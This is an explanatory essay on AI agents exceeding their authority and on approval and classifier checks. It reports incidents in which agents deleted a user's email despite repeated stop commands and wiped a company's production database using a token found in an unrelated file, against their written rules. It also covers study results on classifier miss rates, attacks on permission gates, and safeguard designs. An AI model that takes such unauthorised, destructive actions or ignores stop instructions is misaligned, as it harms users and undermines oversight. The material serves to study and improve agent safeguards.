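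Agents took a forbidden action in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing a task did not show that an agent had behaved well. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when their materials contained a planted malicious instruction (17.6%). Defences against attackers would therefore fail to prevent many of the forbidden actions.

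In 31.8% of runs, the agent consulted the user before finishing. It overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that consulting the user prevents overstepping, because the agent may have done so more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see.

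Zhang and colleagues' results are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will overstep in a particular office. Their study may overstate the rate, because they built the tasks from known failures, which probably makes them harder than ordinary work, and because a real company might block many of the forbidden actions. It could also understate the rate, because it counted only the forbidden actions listed for each task and the tasks were short. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised is therefore too strong.

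### The instruction an agent lost

In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, who was using it on a home computer. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to".

This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was much larger. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when an agent reaches that limit, its harness replaces older material with a shorter summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that this process, called compaction, loses detail. Yue said compaction had lost her original instruction.

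Her screenshots show four messages to the agent from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m. She first asked what it was doing, then told it three times to stop, but it continued. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all its processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

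Yue had asked to review the agent's suggestions before it acted, but nothing outside the model enforced this. The agent had permission to delete mail throughout, and her instruction was one sentence in a conversation that the harness could shorten. With read-only access, the agent could have made suggestions but not carried them out. A stop button that worked from her phone would have limited the damage.

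The test inbox was a sensible precaution, but it could not reveal a fault that appeared only with a large amount of mail.

Afterwards the agent offered to add her request to its permanent rules. A rule stored in a separate file survives compaction, but it works only if the model follows it.

### The rule an agent did not follow

Two months later, on Friday 24 April, an agent with such rules deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that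 hosted PocketOS's data.

To do this it needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete data. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. The backups appeared to be gone too, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

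Railway later recovered all the data. Its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main events and explains why one request was enough. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect immediately.

Several barriers failed or were missing:

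- **The written rule.** The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. It had the rule and did not follow it.
- **The token's permissions.** Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating them did not make the choice clear. In either case, a token for managing web addresses could delete a database.
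- **The delay.** A 48-hour wait would have given Crane time to cancel the deletion, and Railway has since added one for requests from software.
- **The backups.** The same request made the backups appear to be gone, so Crane could not use them on the day. Railway now delays their deletion as well.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model writes such explanations afterward and may produce whatever fits the question.

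These can fairly be called ordinary security failures, since a careless engineer with the same token could have done the same damage. But an engineer would be less likely to search unrelated files for a password to solve a minor testing problem. Railway had also put its delay on the route people usually use, and the agent used a different one.

### Setting permissions by action

Both incidents suggest that limits should depend on the action and that something other than the agent's own model should enforce them. Surapani and colleagues propose three risk tiers. For low-risk reading, the agent uses an access token with narrow permissions and keeps a log. For medium-risk operations, the service that receives the request checks the authority of both the agent and the user. For high-risk actions, which include external messages, payments, deletions and changes to permissions, the person who delegated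 the task must approve again.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a more detailed scheme for software security, based on five criteria:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Consequence | How much harm would a wrong action do? |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo it, and how quickly? |
| Time | Must it happen before a competent person could review it? |
| Verifiability | Can something independent of the agent check it? |
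| Adversarial exposure | Could an attacker influence the information behind it? |

The answers determine the highest permitted level of autonomy. At level 0 a person does the work, and at level 1 the agent only advises. At level 2 it acts after a person approves the specific action. At level 3 it acts alone within preset limits, but a person can intervene and reviews a sample of its actions afterwards. At level 4 it acts alone, and people hear about it later or not at all.

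Level 4 is only for actions that have minor consequences, can be reversed quickly and automatically, have a good independent check and are little exposed to attackers. An action that fails one of these tests can be at level 3, and so can an urgent action that is easy to reverse or check. Severe or irreversible actions that can wait belong at level 2. An action is limited to level 1 if nothing can check it well and it is either severe or exposed to attackers.

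Ghanem's test of independence is useful for any check on an agent. A tester plants errors the agent did not make, then compares how often the checker misses those with how often it misses the agent's own. If the checker misses 10% of the planted errors and 30% of the agent's, the ratio is 3, and three times as many of the agent's errors get through as the planted errors alone would suggest. A ratio of 1 means the agent and the checker fail independently.

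### Reading a file, sending an email and deleting a database

Applied to three common actions, with the stricter limit wherever two of the rules fit, Ghanem's scheme gives:

| | Read a file in the project folder | Reply to a customer's email | Delete a production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low | Moderate | High |
| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | Cannot be recalled | Slow or impossible |
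| Time | Can wait | Can wait | Can wait |
| Verifiability | A fixed rule can check the folder | A fixed rule can check the address but not the content | A fixed rule can check whether a live service uses it |
| Adversarial exposure | Low | High, because an outsider wrote the message | Low, if the request came from staff |
| Highest level | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The scheme sets a stricter limit for an email than for a database deletion because it gives a lot of weight to whether something independent can check the action, and no simple rule can tell whether a reply is accurate. The difference is small in practice, because a person decides in both cases. Under the three-tier scheme, the email and the deletion both need fresh approval.

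The three tiers are easier to apply, but they treat sending a note to a supplier the same as deleting a company's records. An agent that sends 200 external emails a day would need 200 approvals, and Ghanem warns that frequent approvals turn into rubber-stamping. The five criteria allow finer distinctions but leave each organisation to decide what counts as "low" or "high", so two managers could place the same email at different levels. Neither proposal includes a test of whether it prevents accidents.

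The same command can also belong at different levels, depending on what it acts on. Deleting a test database that software rebuilds every night might be level 4. In the PocketOS case, the agent wrote that it had mistaken a production volume for a staging one, so it would have chosen the wrong level for itself. The hosting service knew which volume a live system was using, so it is better placed to apply the limit.

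Judging actions one at a time can also miss a dangerous sequence. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and permission to send email, but using one after the other could leak the file. At PocketOS, the damage began when the agent read a file that happened to contain a token. Surapani and colleagues therefore want checks to consider what an agent has already read and done.

### When can approval be relaxed?

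An organisation can require approval for most of an agent's actions at first, then for fewer as evidence accumulates. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a restricted pilot to real work. Ghanem wants a named person to record each decision to widen an agent's limits, and the checks on the agent to be measured again whenever the model changes.

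The evidence has to cover the action in question. If careful reviewers find no errors in 3,000 of an agent's emails, the rule of three puts the error rate for similar emails at 0.1% or less. Reviewing that many takes 15 days at 200 emails a day. The result gives little evidence of how the agent will handle deletions, just as its performance on Yue's small inbox gave little evidence of how it would handle her large one.

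An agent may never perform a rare action often enough to show that it is accurate enough to act alone. If it deletes one database a month, showing an error rate below 1% would take 300 deletions without a mistake, or 25 years. Test deletions on copies can supply some of the evidence sooner, provided the copies resemble the real system. Until there is enough evidence, keeping a person's approval and a 48-hour delay is a small burden for something that happens twelve times a year.

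## Can an automatic check replace human approval of an agent's actions?

A person can think carefully about one database deletion a month, but this is harder when a coding agent asks for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally prompted users to approve most commands and file changes before they ran. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

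Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a permission classifier, a separate model that decides whether a proposed action may run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March, and it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions.

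### How auto mode decides

Claude Code takes each proposed action through a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. **The user's own rules.** A rule can allow a command, forbid it or force a permission prompt. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. **Routine file work.** The agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without review, apart from some protected files. Users can normally inspect and reverse such edits later.
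3. **The classifier.** It reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.

In the version that Anthropic described in March, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the results of the agent's tools or the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one from a list, the classifier can't tell whose job it is because it doesn't receive the list.

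When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the blocked action doesn't run.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that violate them. But it finds these limits by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove them, as it removed Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings to block anything that must never happen.

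### How often was the classifier wrong?

For the March article, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. The quick first stage alone would have missed 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions.

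Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be false alarms. If 10 of every 10,000 actions overreach, the classifier stops about eight of them and also blocks about 40 ordinary ones. This is tolerable because after a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one more attempt. The miss rate matters more but is less certain. It was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

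In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The person who made the request would know this if they read the approval prompt.

Anthropic wrote that auto mode was substantially better for people who had turned off approval prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who checked every action carefully. Its next study tested how carefully people check actions.

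### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

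The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
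| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and human approval of every action would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier would have stopped alone.

The two checks also overlapped more than independent checks would. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the checks had been independent, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six, and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%. Some commands probably looked harmless, so both the testers and the classifier missed them.

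People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since people approved most dangerous commands even near the start.

The 13.6% is the "weak review" figure from the earlier calculation, where it allowed an error rate of about 0.012%. A check that catches 89% would allow about 0.09%.

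Fewer interruptions also mean that agents do more. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, though this doesn't mean it takes nine times as many actions in total. On the experiment's figures, if agents attempted about eight times as many dangerous actions, the classifier would let through as many as the testers did.

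### How far can the result be trusted?

Anthropic tested its own product, and the company benefits if customers can leave the agent running for longer. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers whose own database was at risk would probably check commands more carefully. But to match the classifier, they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, so greater care alone seems unlikely to reverse the result.

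The choice of commands matters more, because they were clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier with a list of dangerous things to block. Anthropic's report of the experiment also gives no false-alarm rate for either side, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from an earlier version and a different set of actions.

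High approval rates in ordinary use are weak evidence that people are careless. By August users were approving 97% of prompts, but most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. OpenAI says that Auto-review, a similar automatic check in its coding tool Codex, approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, and fatigue can't explain that rate. The planted commands are better evidence because the right answer was known in advance.

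Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The samples came from sessions that the safety systems had flagged, not from all sessions. Suppose the systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. At the reported rates, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. People also choose the mode to suit the task. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working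 on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes are serious, and will look worse even if the approvals help.

The results on deliberate attacks conflict. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an outside researcher who later reported successful attacks in small samples.

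### Why did an independent test find an 81% miss rate?

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an earlier version of auto mode in April and found that it missed 81% of unauthorised actions. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Most were deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket when a colleague had a job with nearly the same name. For each request, the researchers had an exact list of what the user had authorised.

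The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unauthorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them. Of those 115, 51 were edits to files in the agent's project folder, which the classifier doesn't normally review. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%). The researchers stress that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of cases.

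A miss rate is an average over the cases the tester chose, so it depends on the mix. A classifier that catches 95% of blatant overreaching and 30% of ambiguous overreaching would miss about 12% of cases if 90% of them were blatant, but about 64% if only 10% were. In the study, file deletion tasks accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without them the overall miss rate would have been 64% instead of 81%.

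A particular company therefore can't assume that its miss rate will be 17% or 81%. Cases like the colleague's job will be rare if its agents mostly work on one developer's own code, but may be common if they manage shared servers. The company can measure the miss rate on its own cases, such as actions that employees rejected or later had to reverse. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. For example, before some commands that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now sends the classifier information about whether there is any.

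Ji and colleagues did not have people review the same actions. Compared with the classifier, people may do better on ambiguous requests than on Anthropic's planted commands, because the user often knows which job is theirs and the classifier doesn't. The paid testers lacked this advantage because the projects weren't their own.

### Checking what a command does

The text of a command often doesn't show what the command will do. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project. A person who reads only the approval prompt has the same problem as the classifier, which may be one reason they miss some of the same commands.

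*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. Caper records which files changed and whether the command tried to contact the internet, and a model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the project and sends the agent the reason.

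The researchers tested Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier. On one set of tasks, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On a second set, which they built so that the harm did not show in the command, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, but this set favours a method that looks at effects. Both the agent and the classifier ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so the results are better evidence about the two designs than about auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

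Observing effects also reduced false alarms. Each dangerous task in the second set had a harmless twin with the same request and command. The researchers' approving model blocked 62% of the harmless twins without the record of effects and 1% with it. The record let the model tell dangerous tasks from harmless ones, whereas asking it for more caution would have made it block more of both.

This works only for effects that stay inside the copy. Caper can restore a deleted file but can't recall an email, so the researchers disconnected the test environment from the internet. A payment or a message still needs a check before it goes out.

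### Approving plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes anything and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. The difference suggests that people read plans and form an opinion about them. It doesn't show that they catch 13 times as many errors in plans, because they may reject a plan for being slow or clumsy, and most commands deserve approval.

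A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, and the user is the best judge of whether it matches what they wanted. A single command may be hard to interpret. If a task takes 200 commands, reading each for ten seconds takes about 33 minutes, and by the fiftieth the user is probably noticing few problems. In the same time, the user could spend ten minutes on the plan, three minutes on each of the five riskiest actions and eight minutes on the finished work.

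Approving a plan can't replace checks on the actions that follow, because agents run into problems the plan didn't mention. A sensible plan for the agent's job at PocketOS, for example, would not have included deleting anything, so approving it would not have protected the database. A user who approves a plan can choose to continue in auto mode, which leaves the user to judge the aim and the classifier to check for departures from it.

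As users gain experience, they seem to shift on their own from approving each action to interrupting the agent when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an Anthropic study that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. But users can only interrupt an agent if they are watching it, and auto mode makes it easier to leave the agent alone overnight.

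### Which actions should still go to a person?

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The customers in Vorwerck's article, whom Anthropic chose to feature, also keep some actions under human review. The Gusto engineer checks each action on live systems by hand. A manager at Garner Health set up auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro personally checks the agent's code reviews before colleagues receive them. These actions are hard to undo, or a classifier can't easily judge their quality.

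Users can keep auto mode for most work and write rules that require a person's approval for chosen commands. These rules come before the classifier, and the first check that applies determines the outcome, so the person's decision appears to replace the classifier's instead of adding to it. A dangerous command could therefore be more likely to run if the person approves prompts out of habit. A company that wants both checks on a production change may have to add the second one itself.

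Limiting what an agent can access helps whether a person or an automatic check approves its actions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. OpenAI likewise says that Auto-review should complement such restrictions, not replace them.

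Making prompts rare should help people stay alert, but testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The few prompts that remain therefore need to show more than the command. A prompt to approve a deletion, for example, should show which database would be removed, whether customers are using it and how recent the last separate backup is, all of which the software can look up.
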